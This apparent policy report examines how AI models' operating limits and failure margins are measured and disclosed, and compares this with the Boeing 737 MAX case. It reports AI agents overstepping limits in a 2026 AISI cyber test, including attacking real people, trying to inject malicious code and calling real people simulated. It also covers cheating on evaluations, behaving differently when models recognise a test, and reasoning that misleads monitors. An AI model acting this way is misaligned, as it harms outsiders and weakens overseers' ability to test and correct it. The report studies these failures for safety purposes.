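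### Longer texts and longer conversations

Some experiments vary one condition over a wide range. In *NoLiMa* (2025), Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues hid one relevant sentence in texts of different lengths and asked a question about it. The question shared almost no words with the sentence, so the model couldn't find the answer by matching words. For example, to work out which character had been to Dresden, a model might have to know that the Semper Opera House is there.

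OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3 percent of the questions correctly when the texts were very short. Its accuracy fell to 95.7 percent at 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 89.2 percent at 8,000, 81.6 percent at 16,000 and 69.7 percent at 32,000. This gradual decline began far below the model's input limit of 128,000 tokens. Most of the other models lost more than half of their short-text score by 32,000 tokens.

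A deployer can use such a curve to find the length limit for any failure rate it accepts. Among the tested lengths, a firm that tolerates 5 percent wrong answers would have to stop at 4,000 tokens, while one that tolerates 20 percent could go to 16,000. The researchers defined a model's "effective length" as the longest text at which it keeps at least 85 percent of its original score, which was 8,000 tokens for GPT-4o. The model's maximum input size, which EU rules require developers to pass on, was 16 times as long.

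Performance can decline more suddenly in conversations. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) compared models given a complete task in one message with models given the same information piece by piece. Average performance across six kinds of task was 39 percent lower in the piecemeal conversations. The models' best results fell only moderately, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled.

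In a smaller experiment, the researchers split tasks into one to eight pieces. Models became much less reliable with just two messages, so a limit of five, for example, would not have protected users. Putting all the pieces into a single message avoided most of the loss. Advising users to state the whole task at once would therefore be a more useful operating limit than a maximum number of messages.

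Both experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may handle longer texts and conversations. Their curves may also be shaped differently, so a deployer would have to repeat the tests rather than just raise the old limits.

### Requests outside the assigned job

Many companies turn a general model into a specialist by giving it written instructions about what it may answer. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow such instructions. The researchers set up 21 specialist agents on each of 20 openly available models and gave each agent suitable questions as well as 3,351 off-topic ones, such as a maths question for a medical scheduling assistant. They then had another model disguise the off-topic questions as relevant requests without changing what they asked.

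| Model | Suitable questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99% | 99% | 29% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 100% | 70% | 4% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 74% | 94% | 18% |
| Mistral (24B) | 73% | 100% | 76% |

In the English tests, the largest Qwen model almost never answered plain questions outside its assigned domain, but it answered 71 percent of the same questions when the wording disguised them. A deployer who tested only with plain questions would miss this failure. The Mistral model resisted disguised questions much better, but it also refused more than a quarter of the questions it should have answered.

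The refusal rate also depended on language. The same Qwen model refused 40 percent of disguised questions in Chinese and 62 percent in Hindi. Larger models did not always refuse more often. In English, the version with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) refused 46 percent of the disguised questions, while the version with 14 billion refused 16 percent.

Lei and colleagues combine the results into one score, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate and the average refusal rate. For the large Qwen model, the average refusal rate is (99.32 + 28.70) / 2 = 64.01 percent, and the score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01), or about 78 percent. This score is too low for a company whose users have no reason to disguise their questions and too high for one that expects manipulation.

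They argue that an agent that answers a harmless question it was told to refuse has lost control and may also fail on dangerous ones. Their experiment doesn't test whether the first failure predicts the second. A model might answer a maths question at a medical scheduling desk and still refuse to reveal patient records. Reminding models of their instructions substantially improved their refusal of off-topic questions, by 41 percent for Llama-3.3 (70B), so the limit depends partly on how the deployer writes the prompt.

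### Task length as an operating limit

A limit on task length would be simpler for users than a list of subjects. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures how success falls as tasks get longer. It times skilled people on mostly software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the time people took. The model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts 50 percent success. On METR's old set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 27 minutes.

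Few deployers would accept a failure in one task out of five, so they might want the length for 99 percent success. METR's curve has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *t*₅₀)ᵇ)

where *t* is the task length, *t*₅₀ the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. Here *t*₅₀ is 289 minutes. At 27 minutes *p* is 0.8, so (27/289)ᵇ must equal 0.25, which makes *b* about 0.585. For *p* to be 0.99, (*t*/289)ᵇ must equal 1/99, and *t* is then about 0.11 minutes, or 7 seconds.

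For Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, METR gave a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80 percent horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. The same calculation gives a 99 percent horizon of about 4 minutes, which is an upper bound because the 50 percent horizon may be longer than 16 hours. If it were 24 hours and the 80 percent horizon stayed the same, the curve would be flatter, and this better result on long tasks would lower the 99 percent horizon to about 1.6 minutes.

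These numbers lie far outside the range between the two published points, and small errors change them a lot. If Opus 4.5's 80 percent horizon were 40 minutes, its 99 percent point would rise from 7 seconds to about 25. The curve may also have the wrong shape for short tasks. When Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), leading models already completed nearly all tasks that take people less than four minutes. By the rule of three, supporting a 99 percent success rate at one task length would require about 300 different tasks without a failure, but the old set had only about 170 tasks of all lengths.

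Even an accurate 99 percent horizon would be hard for a deployer to use. Someone has to estimate beforehand how long a task would take a skilled person, and two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. METR's tasks also have clear goals that a program can often check, unlike much office work. Like other average scores, the curve doesn't measure how severe a failure is.

Newer models have made this measurement harder. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, cheating heavily compromised METR's investigation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If an agent gets the right answer by cheating, its measured time horizon depends on whether the tester counts that run as a success.

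### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times to test what several models could do. AISI found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

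Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts such actions in 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between about 11 and 35 percent. This rate applies to unusual conditions, because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards that Anthropic uses in its general releases. Some tasks were also faulty. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the instructions sometimes prohibited the only intended route to the solution. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route.

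AISI then replayed the worst case in a simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their earlier work. AISI took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns while another system simulated the outside world's responses.

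This experiment varied the amount of evidence against attacking. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But it continued the attack in every run, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition therefore reduced attacks far more than the evidence did, though with only 25 runs, the remaining attack rate could be as low as 3 percent or as high as 31 percent. A prohibition might work better in the instructions, where developers would normally put it, than in the model's own summary.

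Asking a model about its limits was a poor substitute for testing its behaviour. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The gap between the models' answers and their behaviour depended on the question, and it was clear in three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models to find out how common the behaviour was. They divided the unauthorised attack into five stages, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver harmful code.

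| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason in the model's reasoning for not completing the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
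| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The stages are closer to a failure margin than the final rates are, because they show how far a model went before it stopped. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have a rate of zero, but the right-hand column shows that GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it met or expected obstacles. Its rate might rise with better tools or fewer obstacles. The researchers caution that these labels are only indicative, because many runs contained a mixture of reasons. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its working text, so longer tests might have produced more attacks.

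### When the model recognises the test

A language model may behave differently if it identifies a situation as a test. Mythos 5 considered in only 2 percent of runs that the challenge might be a test of its conduct. Newer Anthropic models considered this much more often and attacked much less.

Suppose a model attacks in 60 percent of runs when it doesn't recognise a test, and never when it does. If it recognises the test in 90 percent of runs, testers will measure an attack rate of 6 percent. In real use, where there is no test to recognise, the rate could still be 60 percent.

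Anthropic and AISI published their analyses on the same day in October 2026. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that newer ones behaved much better. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed to the improvement, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation. Both explanations may be partly true, and the attack rates alone can't separate them because either would lower the rates. A test that the newer models don't recognise, or records of their behaviour in ordinary use, would help distinguish them.

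A simulated test can also overstate the danger, because a model that correctly concludes that nobody is real may attack in the simulation but not in real life. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its attack rate of 32 percent is hard to interpret. AISI still recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them. Some models also claim to be in a simulation during ordinary use.

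False reasoning of this kind could also mislead a runtime monitor that relies on the model's explanation. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* quotes Anthropic as claiming that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour in AISI's test immediately. But Järviniemi and colleagues describe a separate incident at Anthropic in which one of its monitors would probably have missed an attack because the model's reasoning made the attack look acceptable.

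The evidence so far comes from cybersecurity challenges, and the rates may differ for other agents, such as one that books flights. Even so, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk that misaligned behaviour will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because the incidents had made it less certain.

### What changes between versions

The attack rates show how quickly a measured limit can become outdated. The rate rose from 0 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. It fell from 60 percent for Anthropic's Mythos 5 to 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. Deployers therefore can't assume that a new version will perform like the one they tested.

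Other rule-breaking changed less. The Decoder reports how often three OpenAI models cheated in a separate set of AISI tests: the rate was 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5. With 475 runs, chance can move a result by about 3 percentage points in either direction, so if the other models had a similar number of runs, these differences may be due to chance. An automated monitor counted the cases and may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and attributes much of the difference between models to how developers train them.

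A limit found in one model may also disappear in a later version. AISI built a simulated company network with strong defences and asked models to take control of part of it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, whereas GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, with a median time of 42.6 hours and a median cost of $429. GPT-6.2 Astra also always succeeded, and its medians fell to 15.4 hours and $168. An organisation that relied on GPT-5.6 Sol's inability to do this would have lost that protection with the next major version.

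The test was easier in some respects than attacking many real networks. The network had no human defenders, AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than intended. The newer models' success doesn't show how close the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, came to succeeding. Its success rate would be zero whether it failed at the first step or just before the end.

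An update can also make a model better in some areas and worse in others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 compares the model with Opus 5. In long conversations, the new model handled requests about biological weapons better but did worse on surveillance and influence operations. In agent tests without the usual extra safeguards, it helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks most often of all the models compared, and refused malicious requests least often. A security company might welcome the extra help while a school might worry about the fewer refusals, so calling the model safer or less safe overall would not help either of them.

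A deployer therefore needs to know which version it is using and which tests the developer has repeated. A change control plan like those the FDA approves for medical software could require the developer to repeat these tests before each update. For a general-purpose model, the developer would still have to choose which of the model's many limits to retest.

### One model in five parts

METR's measurements and the study by Rabanser and colleagues both include Claude Opus 4.5, so we can attempt a complete statement for two kinds of failure in that model.

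Suppose a deployer limits the model to software tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 minutes. The model fails half of all tasks at a length 4 hours 22 minutes above that limit. That length is 10.7 times the limit, more than twice the lifting hook's factor of 5. But the model already fails one in five tasks at the 27-minute limit, so the margin is zero if the deployer accepts a 20 percent failure rate, and the limit is already past the failure point if the deployer accepts only 1 percent.

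| Part | Software task not completed | Customer-service rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that varies | Time a skilled person would need | Blank: testers did not make any condition harder until violations began |
| Limit | Blank: 27 minutes is the deployer's own choice | Blank |
| Failure | Agent does not complete the task | Wrong charge, unauthorised change, skipped identity check or evaded policy |
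| Distance to failure | 4 hours 22 minutes to even odds; blank for 1 percent failures | Blank |
| Measurement and confidence | METR's old task set; 95 percent interval for the 50 percent horizon runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | 26 airline tasks, with violations judged by a language model |

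## Audits of what AI developers publish

A deployer looking for the operating limits and failure margins of Claude Opus 4.5 would first check the documents that developers release with their models. Several research teams have audited such documents, in samples ranging from three reports to about 98,000 models. The teams found plenty of information about what models can do but much less about where they fail.

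### Model cards and system cards

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). A model card is a short document in which a developer lists a model's intended and out-of-scope uses, the factors that may change its performance, and separate test results for each factor. Their example card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, reports error rates by age and gender and warns against using the program to judge what people feel. A completed card gives the condition that varies, the failure and the measurement, but Mitchell and colleagues did not ask for the distance to failure.

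A system card covers a whole product, including its safeguards and tools. The one OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 mostly described harmful behaviour that testers had found before release and the steps OpenAI took to reduce it. Large developers now publish a system card with most major models, and some cards are more than a hundred pages long. Developers have mostly chosen what to include, although laws such as California's SB 53 now require some of the contents.

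### Scores for thirteen companies

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. Two team members scored each company independently. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

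Earlier editions had a separate category for limitations. The 2025 edition merges it with risks and trustworthiness, so a reader can't tell from the scores how many companies describe their models' weak points in ordinary work. On average, companies earned 32 percent of the points for risks and 40 percent for capabilities. The gap is much wider for test results published at release, where 12 of the 13 companies reported on capabilities but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) reported on risks. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability results help sell a model, while published risks could help customers sue.

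A point on the Index means only that a company published something specific enough. A company that reports a 50% failure rate for its safeguards earns the same point as one that reports a 0.1% failure rate.

The average fell from 58 in 2024, but 55 of the 100 indicators are new, others are stricter, and the team assessed a different set of companies. The drop is therefore weak evidence of growing secrecy. Cases where a company stopped publishing a particular fact are better evidence. In 2024 Amazon promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it wrote that it doesn't publicly disclose versioning protocols for its Nova models. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency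 Index* (2025).

The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that declined argued that this kind of transparency isn't appropriate for companies that sell to other businesses. Wan and colleagues think business customers may demand more information because they take on some of the risk when they build a model into their own products.

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that no company got more than a C+ in the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index, which grades safety practices more broadly. The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments. A single letter grade doesn't show whether any of them published an operating limit.

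### Thirty agents

A model's documentation may reveal little about a product that another company builds on it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents as of 31 December 2025. The team filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material, without testing the agents, and at least one person other than the annotator reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of them sent substantive comments.

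Eight of the fields cover safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of these entries, or 56 percent. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 agents there was no information about outside testing. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks.

Only four agents had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For many of the others, a deployer has only the documents for the underlying model. These can be misleading, because an agent's failures also depend on its tools, its memory and the permissions its builder gives it. For example, an agent might delete a customer's files, which the same model couldn't do if it only answered questions.

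Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, has one of the highest levels of autonomy in the Index. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it and no outside testing. Security researchers had shown that Comet could treat text on a malicious web page as a command. The public learned of this failure mode from outsiders before Perplexity had published any operating limit for Comet.

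Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, with 66 percent of safety entries empty, compared with 44 percent for chat-based agents. Some vendors may give customers further documents under contract, which an audit of public material would miss. Published material can also lack detail. HubSpot, for instance, names a security company that tested its Breeze agents but does not describe the method or report the results.

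### Limitations sections on Hugging Face

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers about 98,000 models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can share AI models. An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable inventory of a model's components and documentation. The inventories recorded technical limitations for 16,393 models (16.7 percent) and a safety risk assessment for 9,555 (9.8 percent).

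The true shares may be higher, because the inventories may have omitted some limitations stated in the model cards. They contained no evaluation metrics for any of the 98,000 models, whereas *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found such metrics in more than 90 percent of the 100 model cards it analysed from the site. The inventories therefore probably omitted information that was in the cards.

The *Atlas* study also found that the cards often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth. About 60 percent of the cards named out-of-scope uses, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points for the sample of 100.

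*What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of 32,000 model cards, found that completed limitations sections in the top 1,000 cards averaged 161 words, one of the highest averages for any section. But a long section can still lack an operating limit. For example, it could say only that a speech recogniser "may be less accurate in some environments". A single sentence would be more useful if it gave the accuracy as 95 percent in a quiet room and 80 percent next to a busy road.

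### Public summaries of medical devices

The FDA publishes evidence summaries for many devices it has authorised. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covers all 903 AI-enabled devices on the agency's public list up to 31 August 2024. The summaries reported a clinical performance study for about 56 percent of the devices and stated that the company had not done one for another 24 percent.

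*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined what the summaries of 691 devices reported about study design, efficacy, safety and bias. About 95 percent of the summaries gave no demographic information about the patients in the tests. A clinic whose patients are mostly over 80 can't tell from such a summary whether the device was ever tested near its operating limits on people that age.

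Companies also rarely test whether their AI medical devices make patients healthier. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reviewed devices that the FDA had authorised up to 5 December 2025. Patient outcomes are separate from failure margins, since a program may find tumours reliably without helping patients live longer. A low error rate on images is therefore weaker evidence of benefit than a buyer might assume.

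Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, propose, as a hypothesis that still needs testing, that a summary can contain a lot of technical detail and still give outsiders few ways to assess the device. If they are right, longer summaries don't necessarily help outsiders make that assessment, and the same applies to system cards.

### Reports on dangerous capabilities

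Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60 percent of a set of virology questions correctly. This is alarming if expert virologists score 40 percent and less so if they score 90. To interpret the result, readers also need to know whether the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance.

McCaslin and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, with 28 criteria in six categories and examples of good reporting. They argue that many reports don't contain enough information for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with the standard. The developers wrote those reports before the standard existed, so any gaps are not evidence that they refused to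 follow it.

The standard's first version covers only chemical and biological tests, so a developer could meet every criterion and still publish no limit that a deployer can use. Its approach would also suit ordinary failures. For contract summaries, a similar checklist could ask for the lengths of the test contracts, the failure rate at each length and the failure rate of human lawyers.

### Published results in five parts

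The table applies the five-part scheme to two sets of published results. The first comes from the agent tests in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. The second consists of safety scores that IBM gave Wan and colleagues for its Granite model.

| Part | Claude Opus 5.5: security tasks | Granite: harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that varies | Purpose of the request: legitimate, dual-use or malicious | Type of harm, such as violence or leaks of personal information |
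| Limit | Missing | Missing |
| Failure | Model helps with a malicious task or refuses a legitimate one | Model gives a harmful answer |
| Distance to failure | Missing | Missing |
| Measurement | How often the model helped or refused, without the usual extra safeguards | Seven scores between 0.81 and 0.87, where higher is better |

Neither set of numerical results includes a numerical limit. A customer can't convert a Granite score of 0.85 into a share of harmful answers without knowing how IBM calculates the score. The scores that Wan and colleagues quote are also labelled Granite 3.0, although the team assessed IBM on Granite 3.3.

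Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 did worse than Opus 5 on surveillance and influence operations in long conversations. This is a general warning about which subjects a deployer should watch. To set a limit, the deployer would also need to know how many messages it takes for the model's refusals to become unreliable.

ChatGPT Agent has built-in operating limits. According to Staufer and colleagues, it needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at an online checkout, and its terminal has limited network access. OpenAI's system card for the agent also covers tests for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), false statements and several dangerous capabilities. Users can rely on the approval step without knowing how often the agent chooses the wrong product, but they have to catch any wrong choice before paying.

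### What developers know but don't publish

When auditors find no published result for a test, the developer may never have run it, or may have run it without publishing the result. Staufer and colleagues therefore write "none found" when they found no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that something doesn't exist.

At least some of the missing information exists. The seven companies that wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index scored about twice as high as the six for which Wan and colleagues searched public sources. For 59 percent of the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, only companies that wrote their own reports earned a point. After seeing their first scores, companies clarified or added information that raised the average score by almost 10 points.

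Companies that agree to write a report may also be more open in general. The team checked six indicators based on public information, such as whether the company has released the model's weights. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. General openness therefore explains part of the difference in scores, but probably not all of it.

Neither team reran the developers' tests to check the published results, so a false failure rate would earn the same point in either index as an accurate one. Outsiders usually can't rerun the tests either, because only IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation, and no company did so for tests of its safeguards.

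### Reasons for withholding, and replies to them

Some people deliberately search for a chatbot's weak points, a risk that has no equivalent in the weather an aeroplane encounters. If a developer published the exact wording that defeats a safeguard, attackers could copy it. A small failure rate is also much less reassuring when attackers can send many requests. Suppose a safeguard fails independently on one request in 1,000. An ordinary user who sends 20 requests a day would encounter a failure about once every 50 days, but an attacker whose program sends 1,000 requests would have a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

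This is a good reason to withhold the wording, but a weaker reason to withhold the failure rate. Software companies already ask researchers to report flaws privately so that the flaws can be fixed before publication, and the developers of 18 of the 30 agents in Staufer and colleagues' index have a programme for such reports. Eight of the 13 companies in the Transparency Index disclose how they protect their models against theft, including Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for keeping other information secret. Many failures also have nothing to do with attackers. For example, a model may start to omit penalty clauses when a document reaches a certain length, and few people could use that information to harm a law firm.

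Another worry is that developers will train their models on published tests. Aircraft manufacturers also design wings to pass a known test, but a wing that passes can hold 1.5 times its limit load, whereas a model that has memorised the answers may be no better at other questions. Suppose a model trained on 100 of a test's 500 questions answers all of those correctly, but only 70 percent of the other 400. Its score is (100 + 280) / 500, or 76 percent, which overstates its ability by 6 percentage points.

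Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the method, the results and a few sample questions while keeping the rest private, or by writing new questions for each round. This makes the test harder for outsiders to repeat, so someone independent needs access to the private questions. Developers could also measure how much their test questions overlap with their training data, but none of the 13 companies adequately discloses this overlap.

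In the statements that Wan and colleagues quote, companies most often cite trade secrecy as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic's entry lists the information as proprietary for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argues that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and attackers reconstruct its methods. This argument is strongest for information about how a company builds a model. A failure rate reveals much less about that, just as a drug label can give a toxic dose without revealing how to make the drug.

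Publishing a failure rate can hurt a company's sales if competitors quote it in their advertisements and keep their own rates secret. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to publish first, and a rule requiring all of them to publish would remove that disadvantage. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose a great deal without such a rule, though IBM may have less to lose than a company whose main product is a popular chatbot.

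Developers can also object that figures go out of date with every update, and old figures can mislead in either direction, as the attack rates for successive OpenAI and Anthropic models showed. A developer can reduce this problem by printing the model version and test date next to each figure, rerunning the tests before an update, and marking the figures it hasn't rechecked. All 13 companies already publish a change log, but six of them, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, have no public versioning protocol, so their customers may not know which model a published figure describes.

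### Different documents for different readers

Many of these objections are to publishing everything for everyone. Under tiered disclosure, the regulator gets the full data, the deployer gets the limits and the public gets a summary. For the triage program that its provider tested with all readings present, one missing and two missing, it might work like this:

| Reader | Ordinary failures | Deliberate attacks |
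|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Test logs and results for every combination of missing readings | Working examples of each attack |
| Hospital | All three rates, and an instruction to stop using the program when two readings are missing | Failure rates, and how to report an attack |
| Public | Declared accuracy, the limit and the date of the test | Who tested the program and whether it met the required standard |

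Parts of such a system already exist. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several developers share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI safety institutes. The FDA likewise receives more evidence about a medical device than the device's public summary contains.

The middle tier is hard to keep confidential. A hospital supplier with 50 customers can ask each to sign a confidentiality agreement, but a company selling chatbot access may have a million customers, and an attacker can become one of them. Developers of widely sold models should therefore assume that anything they tell deployers will become public.

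Limits also have to pass through several companies. For HubSpot's Breeze agents, OpenAI makes the underlying models, HubSpot builds the platform, and another business sets up and runs the agent. Staufer and colleagues point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every use and that its customer can't inspect the model. If OpenAI gave HubSpot a limit on document length, for example, the customer would benefit only if HubSpot passed it on or built it into the product.

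The top tier works only if the regulator has enough skilled staff to find the mistakes in what it receives. Outside experts can't correct a test they can't see, which is an argument for publishing at least the method. The regulator could also publish the margin it requires and confirm that a product meets it, while keeping the detailed results private, as with the factor of 1.5 for aeroplane wings.

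## What accidents and user studies show about stating limits

Tiered disclosure prevents harm only if the people who are told about a limit can act on it. Accident reports describe what happened when users had never heard of a limit, or knew about it and exceeded it. Experiments measure how people's reliance on a system changes when they learn where it errs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, and they pushed the nose up when the aeroplane flew at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the handling comply with the rules.

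*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains how MCAS worked. The system was active only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. If a single sensor showed too steep an angle, MCAS turned the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds later.

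On 29 October 2018, one sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20 degrees higher than the other. The flight-control software MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew didn't fully counter the last few pushes, and all 189 people on board died. Another crew had flown the same aeroplane with the same fault on its previous flight. They switched off the electric trim that moves the stabiliser, adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely. On 10 March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than its counterpart, and 157 people died.

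Boeing had classed an unintended MCAS activation as "major", two classes below catastrophic. It assumed that pilots would recognise the movement, respond immediately and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabiliser as MCAS would but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, that sensor also set off the stall warning and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed, so the accident crews faced a harder problem than the test pilots had. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from Boeing's assumptions.

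The safety of MCAS depended on how quickly a pilot could recognise the fault among several alarms. That speed was effectively an operating limit on the pilot, and nobody had measured it under realistic conditions.

### What Boeing left out, and whom it didn't tell

During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser in one activation from 0.55 to 2.5 degrees, and extended the function from high altitude to relatively low altitude and airspeed. The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (Federal Register, 2024) summarises investigations that found Boeing had not adequately disclosed these changes to the agency. Boeing's safety assessments considered a single activation but not repeated ones. If a pilot reverses only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is 3 degrees out of position after three activations, which is more than one full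 activation would move it.

The investigators concluded that Boeing should have classified the failure as catastrophic. Certification rules don't allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so that classification would have ruled out a design in which one faulty sensor could make the system counteract the crew's inputs.

Pilots knew less about MCAS than the regulator did. Boeing did not tell airlines and pilots about it, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution*, and the manuals didn't explain how it worked. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* describes a plan to downplay MCAS and reports that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for it. In a 2021 agreement with Boeing, the Department of Justice stated that the company had deceived the FAA group that decides what extra training pilots need for a new version of an aeroplane.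 The group therefore based its decision on incomplete and inaccurate information.

More disclosure might have prevented the first crash, but the second happened despite it. In November 2018 the FAA ordered airlines to add a warning about repeated nose-down movements to their manuals and tell pilots to switch off the electric trim. Four months later, the Ethiopian crew discussed the right switches and apparently used them. By then the aeroplane was badly out of trim, and the crew had to keep pulling on the controls. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was on again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

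The FAA eventually required new software that compares both sensors, acts only once per event, and never moves the stabiliser so far that a pilot can't counter it by pulling on the control column. These changes limit MCAS itself, so safety depends less on a pilot recalling a procedure.

### The disclosure duty in the 2020 act

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Its disclosure section, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, tells the FAA to require manufacturers of large aeroplanes to submit five kinds of safety-critical information:

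- how any system works and fails if it can, without a pilot's command, operate a function needed to control the aeroplane or change its path or speed;
- the same for autopilots and automatic throttles, including how they show their current mode;
- any failure or operating condition that the company expects to have hazardous or catastrophic results;
- any handling problem that meets the rules only with the help of software;
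- safety assessments of these systems and of any others whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic.

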